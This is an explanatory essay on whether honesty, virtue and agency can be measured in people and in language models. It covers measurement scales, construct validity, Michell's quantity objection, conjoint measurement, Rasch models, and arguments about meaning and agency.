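# The Limits of Measuring Agency, Virtue and Values in People and in AI Systems

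## What does it mean to measure a trait, a virtue or a value?

Psychological measurement assigns numbers to people's abilities, attitudes and character based on what they say and do under set conditions. Its best-known instruments are the intelligence test and the personality questionnaire, and psychologists have also built questionnaires for virtues such as gratitude and courage. AI researchers have borrowed the method by giving language models questionnaires written for people and by building benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for reasoning, honesty or moral judgment. The names of these scores come from ordinary talk about people, so they can mislead readers. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben points out that readers who see a word like "reasoning" applied to a model take it in its human sense and expect the model to have the related abilities that usually accompany reasoning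 in a person (Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*).

Personality questionnaires often include items like "I keep my promises", which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A woman circles 4. A researcher pastes the same item into a chat with a language model, which also answers 4. The researcher would like to treat both answers as evidence about honesty.

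A language model is a computer system that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment comes next. After this training, it can continue almost any text in almost any voice, honest or dishonest. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models, so that highly rated answers become more probable. This shapes how the model follows instructions, what it refuses and how it describes itself. Researchers distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie and yet rarely deceive a user unless asked to. Honesty is a matter of propensity, so a high score on knowing what an honest person would do does not show that the model is honest.

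### Classifying, ranking, scoring and measuring

Classifying means sorting things into kinds, such as promises kept and promises broken. Ranking means putting them in order, such as judging Ana more dependable than Ben without saying how much more. Scoring means applying a rule that turns responses into numbers, such as recording "agree" as 4. Measuring, in the strict sense, also requires the number to represent how much of some attribute is there. Anyone can score a questionnaire, but whether the score measures something depends on facts about the world, not on the scoring rule.

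Not everyone defines measurement so strictly. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent most of the 1930s debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members finished about as divided as they had started. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were disagreeing about what the word "measurement" means. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes that measurement, in the broadest sense, is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Stevens was more interested in which kind of scale the rules produce, and he classified scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing information.

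The numerals on a nominal scale are only labels, like the numbers on football players' shirts, and any two players could swap theirs. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps the order. Equal differences between numbers on an interval scale represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. This is true of centigrade temperature, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a plank of 20 feet is twice as long as a plank of 10. The numbers on a ratio scale can only be multiplied by a constant, as when converting feet to inches.

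The 4 on the promise item looks ordinal, in that it indicates more agreement than a 3 and less than a 5. This matters when researchers average answers. Suppose Ana answers 4 to each of two items about promises, while Ben answers 5 and 2. Ana's mean is 4 and Ben's is 3.5. Now change the label for "strongly agree" from 5 to 10. The five possible answers keep their order, but Ben's mean rises to 6 while Ana's stays at 4. If the answers carry only order, Ana's lead was a product of the labels. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. He also admitted that psychologists compute them anyway and often get fruitful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, find the typology too rigid as a guide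 to analysis. The psychologist Joel Michell objects more fundamentally that his colleagues assume their attributes are quantities without testing the assumption.

### Constructs, latent traits and reliability

No one can measure honesty directly. Psychologists treat it as a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They expect people who have the attribute to act in manner Y in situation X with a certain probability.

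In statistics, a latent trait is an unobserved characteristic that a model uses to explain a pattern of responses. For example, suppose people who agree with "I keep my promises" also tend to agree with "I return what I borrow". A latent trait model gives each person a position on one hidden scale, and the probability of agreeing with either statement rises with that position. If the scale fully explains why the answers are related, then among people at the same position, answers to one statement shouldn't help predict answers to the other. Researchers can check this against data, and a good fit is some evidence for the model. But a model that sorts people into a few distinct types, with no continuous scale, may also fit the same answers, and in either case the researcher supplies the name "honesty".

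Reliability is the degree to which scores repeat or items agree, whatever they measure. The classical theory of tests writes an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E, and reliability = variance of T / variance of X.

If answers across a group have a variance of 1.0, and 0.3 of that is noise that would come out differently on another day, the reliability is 0.7. The "true score", T, is the average score a respondent would get over many imagined repetitions, whatever produces that average. The name is misleading because a true score includes any consistent bias. If a man always rates himself one point too high, that point is part of his true score, so a test can be highly reliable even when it measures vanity. With a language model, an engineer can easily get perfect repetition by setting the model to pick its most probable answer every time, but a thousand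 4s collected this way provide no more information than the first.

Cronbach and Meehl warned test publishers against listing internal consistency, the agreement between a test's items, under the heading of validity. They added that high internal consistency can even lower validity. For example, twenty rewordings of "I keep my promises" would agree closely with one another but wouldn't cover lying, cheating or misleading by silence.

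### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what that support consists of.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of laws that tie constructs to one another and to things people can observe. Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, so anxiety seems the better explanation. To validate the promise item in the same way, a researcher would need a theory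 of honesty specific enough to be proved wrong, with predictions about what friends report, who hands back extra change, and what should be unrelated to the score, such as vocabulary. The method works only among people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out this programme, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

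In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning drawn from a score and the actions based on it, rather than to the test itself, and that the social consequences of using the test are part of the evidence. He named two persistent threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct, or it may pick up something irrelevant, as when students lose marks on a history exam because they read slowly. Michael Kane turned this approach into a procedure, set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The researcher writes down every inference between the response and the final claim, then asks how well the evidence supports each one. More ambitious claims need more support. "She describes herself as someone who keeps promises" follows almost directly from her answer of 4, while "She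 can be trusted with the company's accounts" requires many more inferences.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variation in the outcomes. Correlation is not enough, since taller people tend to weigh more but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. Validation research should therefore study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. In the case of the promise item, honest people presumably keep more of their promises, which should push their answers up. But they may also be readier to remember and admit the ones they broke, which should push their answers down, so a scrupulous person might circle 3 while a braggart circles 5. Honesty would then affect the score in two opposing ways, which a correlation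 alone would not reveal.

Freiesleben compares the three accounts for language models and favors Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, and research on the internal workings of models has so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's inferential approach avoids that difficulty but gives little help in working out what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl's network is easier to build for models than for people, because one model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired. He would start from the networks that psychologists have established for humans and expect to revise them.

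His argument is about capabilities, and it is persuasive for them. If a "reasoning" score predicts which problems a model will solve, users have most of what they wanted. Honesty is harder, because calling someone honest is partly a claim about why they tell the truth. A network made only of behaviours leaves out the why, so we still have to ask what causes the behaviour.

### Agency, values and virtue

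Agency is acting for reasons that are one's own. AI researchers often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. The fuller sense matters to character because it bears on whether someone deserves credit or blame. In *What is Virtue?*, Ratchford, Pawl and colleagues consider someone who acquires a habit through brainwashing. She may even understand the point of what she does, but the habit and the acts that come from it are not properly hers.

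Values are what a person or system treats as worth pursuing or protecting, as shown in statements, choices or conduct. These can differ, and a questionnaire measures only the statements. A man may say that promises are sacred and choose to keep them in every hypothetical case, yet every year forget the birthday dinner he promised his sister he would attend.

Virtue is the most demanding of the three ideas. It is a stable disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well, for the right reasons. A person can have a disposition without showing it. In an example from Ratchford and colleagues, a courageous activist keeps her courage while her opponents are quiet and she has nothing to fear. They define virtues as deep-seated habits that contribute to flourishing and produce acts done well, with the right motivation and reason. They don't count reflexes as habits of this kind. Someone who automatically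 gives way in every conflict, and so says nothing when a colleague uses a racial slur about his friend, is not showing the virtue of peaceableness.

The parts are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a woman has casually told a friend that she will help him move house on Saturday. Perception is noticing that this counted as a promise. Emotion is being bothered by the thought of leaving him to move alone. Her motive is that she gave her word and he is relying on it, rather than fear of what people will say. She also needs judgment, which Aristotle called practical wisdom, to see that a child's high fever would release her from the promise but a better invitation would not. Action is turning up and helping. Stability is doing the same sort of thing next year, for people she likes less and when it is harder. The questionnaire item "I keep my promises" covers the action and perhaps a little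 of the stability, and it relies entirely on the respondent's own account.

### What the 4 has to rest on

For the woman's 4 to be evidence of honesty, she has to understand "promise" roughly as the test's writer did, including casual assurances. She has to remember her record well enough and report it frankly. We can't safely assume frankness, because Cronbach and Meehl's list of findings that limit a test's validity includes changes in score when testers tell people to look good to an employer instead of telling the truth. Her 4 also has to mean about what other people's 4s mean. Finally, keeping promises has to reflect honesty, which it does only in part, since a loyal accomplice can keep every promise he makes and still lie to the police.

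The model's 4 depends on all of this and more. The word "I" has to refer to something definite, either the model in this one chat, under these instructions, or the model across all its conversations. The model also has to have made promises. A model working on a long task may promise to rerun a check at the end, and a researcher can count how often it does so, but a model with no access to its earlier conversations can't consult them when it answers the item. Most importantly, the answer has to depend on whether the model keeps its promises. It could instead come from how people in the training text fill in questionnaires, from what raters rewarded, or from response bias, a tendency to choose an answer for its position or label.

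Researchers could run one check on a model that they could not run on a person. They could train a copy of the model to break its promises, then give the item to both the original and the copy. If both still answered 4, the answer would not reflect whether a model keeps its promises.

Even if a researcher secured all of this for the woman and the model, four objections would remain. Honesty may not be a quantity, in which case the gap between a score of 3 and a score of 4 has no size. The same behaviour can come from different reasons, and a score for behaviour does not separate them. Nobody can score goodness without first adopting a moral standard, and people disagree about which standard is right. Finally, measuring a person or a model can change what they do, so that the score matches their behaviour only during the test.

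## Are psychological attributes quantities, or only orderings?

The gap between a 3 and a 4 on an honesty questionnaire has a size only if honesty is a quantitative attribute, meaning that differences in honesty can be compared in size and added together. Length is quantitative. The difference between a 2-foot plank and a 5-foot plank equals the difference between a 7-foot plank and a 10-foot plank, and the two differences add up to 6 feet. Other attributes may allow only comparisons of more, less or equal. Most people could rank three apologies by sincerity, but few could explain what it would mean for the gap between the first and second to be twice the gap between the second and third.

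Since 1990, Joel Michell has been asking his fellow psychologists for evidence that abilities, traits and attitudes are quantities, as length is. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) defines measurement as physicists do, as the discovery or estimation of the ratio between a magnitude and a unit of the same attribute. A plank measures 2.5 metres if its length is 2.5 times that of a metre. Such ratios exist because lengths have an additive structure. Whenever two lengths differ, a third length makes up the difference, and lengths add up to the same total in any order. In 1901, the mathematician Otto Hölder listed these conditions in full and proved that real numbers can express the ratios wherever the conditions hold.

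Hölder's conditions apply to the amounts of an attribute, so an attribute can be a quantity even if combining objects does not add their amounts. Temperature is a quantity, for example, although mixing two cups of water at 20 degrees does not give water at 40 degrees. Logic does not guarantee that every attribute meets these conditions, so Michell divides quantification into two tasks. Scientists first have to find out by experiment whether the attribute is quantitative, and only then can they build instruments to estimate how much of it there is. He thinks psychologists skipped the first task.

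### Where the objection came from

In 1860 Gustav Fechner set out to measure the intensity of sensations. He found series of stimuli in which each was just noticeably stronger than the one before, and he counted each step as one unit of sensation. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that nobody can say what it means for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. He compared this to asking which length equals a second. He thought a step between two faint sensations differs in kind from a step between two strong ones, so the two steps have no common measure. The American psychologist Edwin Boring named this argument the "quantity objection" in 1921, though he did not accept it.

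Michell points out that Fechner assumed what he needed to show. Suppose a listener judges that tones A and B differ in loudness by as much as tones P and Q, and that B and C differ by as much as Q and R. If differences in loudness are quantities, A and C must differ by as much as P and R. A listener might well judge otherwise, so an experiment could have produced evidence against Fechner's assumption.

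The dispute peaked in 1940, when the British Association's committee on sensory measurement published its final report. The report used Stevens's loudness scale as its example, and the members who were not psychologists concluded that such methods were not measurement. Six years later, Stevens published a much broader definition of measurement, which does not require anyone to first establish that the attribute is a quantity. In the psychology library of a large European university, Michell later found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's definition, and none came close to the physicists' definition.

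Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, went further and called psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, pathological. He meant that its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it, and then ignore or disguise that failure. He traced the habit to an ancient conviction that everything real is numerical. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, added that competition for research grants gave psychologists a reason to make their field look like physics. If he is right, these motives would explain why psychologists neglected the question of whether psychological attributes are quantities, but they don't help answer it.

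### A test that uses only order

Nobody can lay two sensations end to end, and for a long time many critics took this to mean that sensations could not be measured as quantities. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which provides an indirect way to look for additive structure. A researcher takes two factors that jointly produce an outcome and uses only the order of the outcomes to check whether the factors trade off against each other as amounts would.

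Suppose researchers follow three people, Carl, Ben and Ana, and count how many promises each keeps out of 100 that are hard to keep, 100 of medium difficulty and 100 that are easy. The numbers are invented.

| | Hard (x1) | Middling (x2) | Easy (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (a1) | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Ben (a2) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Ana (a3) | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Write (a2, x1) for the number of hard promises that Ben keeps, and so on. Now suppose that each person contributes a definite amount, f, that each kind of promise contributes a definite amount, g, and that the number of promises kept rises with the sum of the two. Then:

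(a2, x1) ≥ (a1, x2) means that f(a2) + g(x1) ≥ f(a1) + g(x2)

(a3, x2) ≥ (a2, x3) means that f(a3) + g(x2) ≥ f(a2) + g(x3)

If both are true, the sum of the left sides is at least the sum of the right sides. The terms f(a2) and g(x2) appear on both sides of that new inequality, and cancelling them leaves:

f(a3) + g(x1) ≥ f(a1) + g(x3), which means that (a3, x1) ≥ (a1, x3)

This condition is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out, and the table satisfies it. Ben keeps more hard promises than Carl keeps middling ones (30 against 25), and Ana keeps more middling promises than Ben keeps easy ones (65 against 60). The condition therefore requires Ana to keep at least as many hard promises as Carl keeps easy ones, and she does (50 against 40).

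In a second table, Ana's 50 and Carl's 40 have changed places:

| | Hard (x1) | Middling (x2) | Easy (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (a1) | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Ben (a2) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Ana (a3) | 40 | 65 | 80 |

Every row and column still rises, so Ana still ranks above Ben and Ben above Carl on every kind of promise. Ben also still keeps more hard promises (30) than Carl keeps middling ones (25), so replacing Carl with Ben makes at least as much difference as replacing hard promises with middling ones. Likewise, Ana still keeps more middling promises (65) than Ben keeps easy ones (60), so replacing Ben with Ana makes at least as much difference as replacing middling promises with easy ones. If these differences had sizes that added up, replacing Carl with Ana would make at least as much difference as replacing hard promises with easy ones. But Ana now keeps only 40 hard promises while Carl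 keeps 50 easy ones, so no renumbering of the nine results that preserves their order can make this table additive.

Many comparisons in such a table provide no evidence about whether dependability is a quantity. Ana will keep more easy promises than Carl keeps hard ones either way. Michell shows that evidence for quantity can come only from comparing a better performer on a harder task with a worse performer on an easier one, because the order of people and tasks does not determine which of the two will do better. All three comparisons in double cancellation are of this kind.

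Passing the test doesn't prove that dependability is a quantity. Double cancellation is the best known of an infinite series of similar conditions, and any finite table can test only some of them. The theory also includes assumptions that no finite set of data can test directly. The result could also be due to chance, since 65 against 60 could easily be reversed in the next hundred promises. Failing the test doesn't prove that dependability is only an ordering, because a person's dependability and a promise's difficulty might both be quantities that combine in some way other than addition.

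### Why averages depend on the answer

Relabelling the answers removed Ana's lead over Ben on the promise items, and it can also change which of two groups has the higher mean. Suppose the two members of group A both score 3 on a questionnaire, while the members of group B score 1 and 4. A's mean is 3 and B's is 2.5. Relabelling the top answer as 10 instead of 4 raises B's mean to 5.5, above A's.

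Suppose group A took a course in honesty and group B did not. A researcher who concludes from the original means that the course worked assumes that the gap between 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between 3 and 4. That assumption is either true or false if honesty is a quantity, but if honesty is only an ordering, there is no fact about which gap is larger. Such conclusions affect what governments and doctors do. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* observes that researchers routinely average happiness and depression scores to judge whether social policies and antidepressants work.

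### Can a statistical model supply the evidence?

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accepted part of Michell's charge. They agreed that classical test theory treats the true score as a quantity and is largely untestable, because nobody can carry out the repetitions that define that score, and that many psychologists simply add up answers and call the total a measurement. But they thought the charge did not apply to item response theory, the family of latent trait models that most specialists now use.

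The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model. It gives each person a position θ on the latent trait and each item a difficulty β on the same scale, and it sets the probability of a correct answer at:

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

In the Rasch model, a person whose position equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Her chance is about 73% if she is one unit above the difficulty and about 88% if she is two units above. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − β, her position minus the item's difficulty, so the person and the item make separate contributions that add. Several psychometricians therefore regard the model as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement, which was originally a deterministic theory.

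Borsboom and Mellenbergh stressed that psychometricians routinely test these models against data and often reject them. A test of fit checks the assumption that the trait is a quantity together with the assumptions that one trait accounts for all the answers and that the probability curve has the right shape. But scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, a point philosophers associate with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. If testing assumptions together made psychometrics pathological, it would make all of science pathological too.

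They also doubt that double cancellation deserves its special status. Like Michell, they believe that psychological attributes exist independently of the tests. Such an attribute need not combine additively with the difficulty of a question. For example, a question might tempt clever people into an overcomplicated answer, making it harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else. The additive pattern would then fail even if intelligence were a quantity. They consider double cancellation a useful check where the additive pattern is plausible, but not a definition of measurement.

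Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that he had accused psychometricians, not their models. Duhem had allowed that a scientist can blame a failed prediction on one assumption if confident of all the others. So Michell looked at how textbooks on item response models explain a poor fit. He found that they give a second trait or badly behaved items as possible explanations, but never the possibility that the trait isn't a quantity. Psychometricians also discard items that spoil the fit, which makes a good fit less impressive. Questions based on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, which puts stages in order but assigns no amounts, have fitted the Rasch model. This shows that a good fit doesn't require a quantitative theory, though it doesn't show that the children's ability isn't a quantity.

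Michell finds it paradoxical that a Rasch model depends on error to measure distances between people and items. If chance played no part, people would pass every item up to their own level and fail every item above it. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, puts people and items in order but gives no distances. A Rasch model derives the distances from how often people deviate from this pattern, combined with an assumption about how the deviations are distributed. Michell argues that better experimental control would therefore remove the measurement along with the error. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze and loses sight of them when the haze clears.

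The paradox is less damaging than it sounds, because errors can carry information about distances. A perfect pan balance shows only which of two weights is heavier. A worn one that tips the wrong way 40% of the time for one pair of weights and 5% of the time for another also gives some idea of which pair is closer in weight. But we trust the worn balance because we have separate grounds for treating weight as a quantity, and because we can study its errors using weights we already know. Psychologists have no known amounts of honesty with which to study the errors in their tests.

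The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that fitting an item response model does not by itself test whether a trait is a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a poor fit could be evidence that it isn't. But Michell found that the textbooks don't consider this explanation when a model fails, and if psychometricians never consider it, they learn nothing from the failure about whether the trait is a quantity.

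### The precedent of the thermometer

Some psychologists grant that they have not yet measured quantities but expect to one day, as happened with temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle had objected that heat could not be a quantity, because two warm bodies brought together do not make a greater heat the way two lengths make a greater length. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Larroulet Philippi draws on histories by Hasok Chang and David Sherry, in which no single experiment established that temperature is a quantity and the work took centuries. Investigators assumed that it was a quantity and proposed relations between temperature and other quantities. They protected their instruments from changes in air pressure and from differences between flasks. They then used the readings to make predictions, which were approximately right.

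The example of temperature shows that an attribute we first know only as more or less can turn out to be a quantity. It is much weaker evidence that honesty or depression will turn out to be one too. Michell replies that one attribute's success implies nothing about the rest, and Sherry himself left it to psychologists to decide whether the comparison was encouraging. Histories of measurement also mostly cover successes, and to judge the odds we would need to know how many attributes people tried to quantify and gave up on.

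### Is there a proof that it cannot be done?

If psychological attributes are not quantities, more time and research will not make it possible to measure them as quantities. Larroulet Philippi asks whether anyone has shown that they are not. He first sets aside complaints about particular instruments, which can presuppose that the attribute is a quantity. For example, a critic who suspects that happiness ratings rise more slowly than happiness itself is assuming that happiness comes in amounts. He then distinguishes four arguments that are all called the "quantity objection", and thinks none of them is decisive.

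As Boring summarized the objection, a strong sensation is not made up of weaker ones in the way a heavy weight can be made up of lighter ones. Larroulet Philippi uses "extensiveness" for the requirement that an object's amount of an attribute come from the amounts in its parts. Temperature and density are widely accepted as quantities, but they don't meet this requirement.

Von Kries argued mainly that he could not conceive of sensations as adding up, and he expected that others could not either. But Fechner evidently could, so a critic still has to show why nobody should think of sensations this way.

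Homogeneity is more promising. The French mathematician Jules Tannery argued that adding to a quantity means adding more of the same kind of thing. An object that grows hotter in the hand eventually causes pain, which is a different kind of sensation from warmth. Larroulet Philippi agrees that increments must be of the same kind to be compared, but he objects that the critics never explain how much difference in kind is too much.

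Tannery also argued that sensation is not a quantity because different nerves are at work in warmth and in pain. But many attributes have varied causes. One animal may be fit because it has longer legs, and another of the same species because it has better sight. If varied causes ruled out a quantity, many other attributes would be excluded too.

Michell's recent work develops the argument from homogeneity. His main example is a scale of independence for elderly people, with twelve items that include climbing stairs, bathing, dressing and bladder control. Someone who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, and Michell sees no common substance, "independence", that one loss reduces more than the other. He makes the same argument about mathematical ability,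 because the knowledge needed to move from easy problems to moderate ones differs from the knowledge needed to move from moderate problems to hard ones. In places he claims only that an ordinal structure is the most plausible conclusion. His argument extends to honesty. If one man stops padding his expenses and another starts admitting his mistakes at work, both have become more honest, but it is hard to see what would make one change larger than the other.

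Larroulet Philippi replies that a quantity does not have to resemble a substance, since gravitational force does not. He also shows that Michell's account implies that some attributes aren't even orderings, which is more than Michell wants. Suppose one woman can climb stairs but not bathe herself, and another can bathe but not climb stairs. If independence is just the collection of abilities, neither woman is more independent, since each can do something the other can't, and they aren't equally independent either. Honesty has the same problem when one person never lies but often breaks promises and another does the reverse. Comparisons between virtues, such as kindness and justice, may be harder still.

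His main reply is that psychologists don't have to identify the attribute with the collection of abilities. They can follow Cronbach and Meehl and postulate an underlying attribute that shows itself in the abilities and need not differ in kind even if they do. This leaves measurement possible, but it suits some attributes better than others. A single ability plausibly lies behind most of a child's answers on a reading test. But someone who thinks that honesty simply consists of telling the truth, keeping promises and dealing fairly cannot use the reply, and someone who looks for a common cause of these habits might find that it is caution or a fear of being caught.

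Larroulet Philippi also insists that after postulating a quantity, researchers have to describe it precisely enough for the description to fail. His model is the study of earthquakes. Older earthquake scales combined effects as different as public panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Charles Richter used one effect, the largest movement recorded by a particular kind of seismometer, and treated magnitude as whatever made that movement vary after he had allowed for distance and other known factors. This led to the predictions that instruments in different places should give the same magnitude for the same earthquake after correction for distance, and that the ratio between the movements caused by two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. Richter at first used only data from Southern California. Later attempts to extend the scale exposed problems, and solving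 them taught seismologists about the interior of the earth.

The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability may be the nearest thing to this in psychology. Its researchers specify a text's difficulty in advance, using the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. They can then check whether easy and hard texts give a pupil the same ability score, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds of answering correctly stays the same at every level of difficulty. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the programme has quantified reading ability. He says such work is an exception, and he cites methodologists who complain that psychologists mostly apply ready-made models with little theory behind them. If those critics are right, he says, there is currently no basis for optimism. A comparable theory of honesty would have to specify, before anyone took the test, how much harder it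 is to admit a mistake that costs £1,000 than one that costs £10.

### What an ordering still permits

Researchers can do a lot with scores that only rank people. They can report who ranks above whom, who falls in the top tenth and who has moved up since last year. They can check whether people who rank high on a questionnaire also rank high in their friends' opinion. Some item response models, developed from R. J. Mokken's work, rank people without assuming a particular probability curve. Michell notes that even specialists in these models consider order sufficient for many uses of tests.

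Some comparisons between groups also hold under any relabelling that preserves the order of the scores. In the example of groups A and B, a randomly chosen member of A outscores a randomly chosen member of B half the time, whether the top answer is labelled 4 or 10. If B's members had scored 1 and 3, no such relabelling could have raised B's mean above A's. In general, A's mean cannot fall below B's if, for every possible score, the share of A's members who score at least that high is no smaller than the share of B's. Researchers can check this condition before they compare means, though few pairs of real groups will meet it.

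Researchers who know only the order of scores cannot compare the sizes of changes. If one pupil's honesty score rises from 1 to 2 and another's from 4 to 5, researchers cannot tell from order alone who improved more, so they cannot conclude that a course helped dishonest pupils more than honest ones. They also cannot weigh a gain on one question against a loss on another. For these comparisons they would need separate evidence about the distances between scores, perhaps from people's choices between gambles, which economists use to build scales of utility.

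Counts of behaviour are quantities. If one version of a language model makes 12 false statements in 1,000 test conversations and another makes 24, the second made twice as many. A developer can use these counts to choose between the versions for similar conversations. But this does not show that the second version is twice as dishonest, and harder conversations might have produced a quite different ratio.

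## Can agency be measured, in people or in AI systems?

Agency is harder to measure than the number of promises a person keeps or false statements a model makes, because it depends on whether someone acts for reasons of their own. Some philosophers and psychologists think that no questionnaire or experiment modelled on the natural sciences can detect this, however well designed. Michell asks whether psychological attributes come in amounts, but these critics go further and doubt that a variable can represent agency. AI researchers have built measures of goal-directedness, a less demanding concept than agency, and face some of the same difficulties.

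### Actions and their meanings

A man who raises his arm at a meeting may be voting, bidding, asking to speak or easing a stiff shoulder. Even an exact recording of the movement would not show which. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1971 that an action's meaning is part of what the action is. The man is voting only if he and the others share a practice in which raised arms count as votes. Taylor concluded that anyone who studies human action has to interpret it, as a reader interprets a difficult text, and that no neutral record of movements can settle a dispute between two interpretations.

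The Oxford philosopher R. Harré made a similar argument against psychological experiments in *The Augmentation of Psychology* (1978). Experimenters change one variable while holding the others fixed, which works only if the variables can change independently. Harré thought it logically impossible to do this with meanings. For example, suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the word "please" makes people more helpful. The word is polite when a stranger says it, but it is a reproach from a wife who has already asked three times, so adding it changes the meaning of her whole request. Harré thought the same method had kept psychologists from studying how people control themselves and gradually shape their own characters.

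Harré still believed that a science of these things was possible. He pointed to experiments, begun by Stanley Schachter, in which people in the same state of physical arousal felt different emotions depending on how they understood their situation. Other psychologists later had trouble repeating the results. Harré also adopted the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's rule that researchers should not describe behaviour so finely that it loses its meaning for the people involved. Psychologists who follow this rule can study stares and glances, because people notice them and respond to what they mean.

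The argument from meaning shows that researchers have to interpret actions before counting them, but they can still count them afterwards. If several observers watch a recording of the meeting and agree on which raised arms are votes, bids or stretches, they can count the votes. They are more likely to disagree about whether an employee who voted with his boss shared her opinion or was afraid of her, which is the question that matters for agency. Morf (2018), in *Agency, Chance, and the Scientific Status of Psychology*, would divide psychology into a natural science and a human science. But a researcher who wants to know how often fear decides votes needs both, because she has to interpret each vote and then compare the numbers.

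### No strict laws

In 1970 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no clause such as "other things being equal". His argument starts from the fact that we attribute beliefs and desires together. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to a friend. Her own explanation helps only if we know what she means by her words. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson's claim that an interpreter must deliver "simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". We choose between interpretations partly by asking which makes her more reasonable. Physicists don't use that test when they describe electrons, so Davidson thought that mental and physical descriptions answer to different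 standards and that no strict law could connect them.

What people believe, want or intend may still be measurable. A thermometer is a good test for fever even though drinking hot tea just beforehand can make the reading misleading. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. They can do so without an exceptionless law. Davidson himself helped run experiments in the 1950s that used people's choices between bets to measure the strength of their preferences.

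Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. Suppose a man who visits his elderly aunt is fond of her and also hopes to inherit her house. Both are reasons to visit, but perhaps only one of them is why he went. If Davidson was right, that is the reason that caused the visit, and researchers can look for evidence of it. For example, they could check whether the man keeps visiting after he learns that his aunt has left the house to a charity.

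His argument about laws makes a scale of agency harder to build. Without strict laws, researchers have no fixed rule for inferring a state of mind from an answer. A dissident who agrees with "I make my own decisions" may be describing her independence, while a fourteen-year-old who agrees may just be annoyed with his parents. Researchers therefore have to check what the answer means each time they use the item with different people.

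### When a construct takes the place of the person

Williams, Gantt and Fischer (2021), in *Agency*, object to psychologists treating abstractions as causes of behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds that people who keep their promises also tend to arrive on time and pay their bills. She postulates a construct, conscientiousness, and says it causes people to keep promises. Williams and his colleagues think she has invented an abstraction, given it causal power and left the person no part in causing the behaviour. They make the same complaint about drives, attitudes, stereotypes and social structures, and even about the word "stimulus", since people see light, objects and shapes but never a stimulus. They also object when researchers treat a construct's good fit with the data as evidence that it exists.

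Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing, and psychologists sometimes make it. If "conscientious" only means that Ana usually keeps her promises, then her conscientiousness doesn't explain why she kept a particular promise. A latent trait that explains differences across a group also need not be a cause in each member. But a construct can also be shorthand for something about the person, such as Ana's readiness to treat her word as binding. An explanation that mentions this readiness still treats Ana as the agent, because it describes how she decides.

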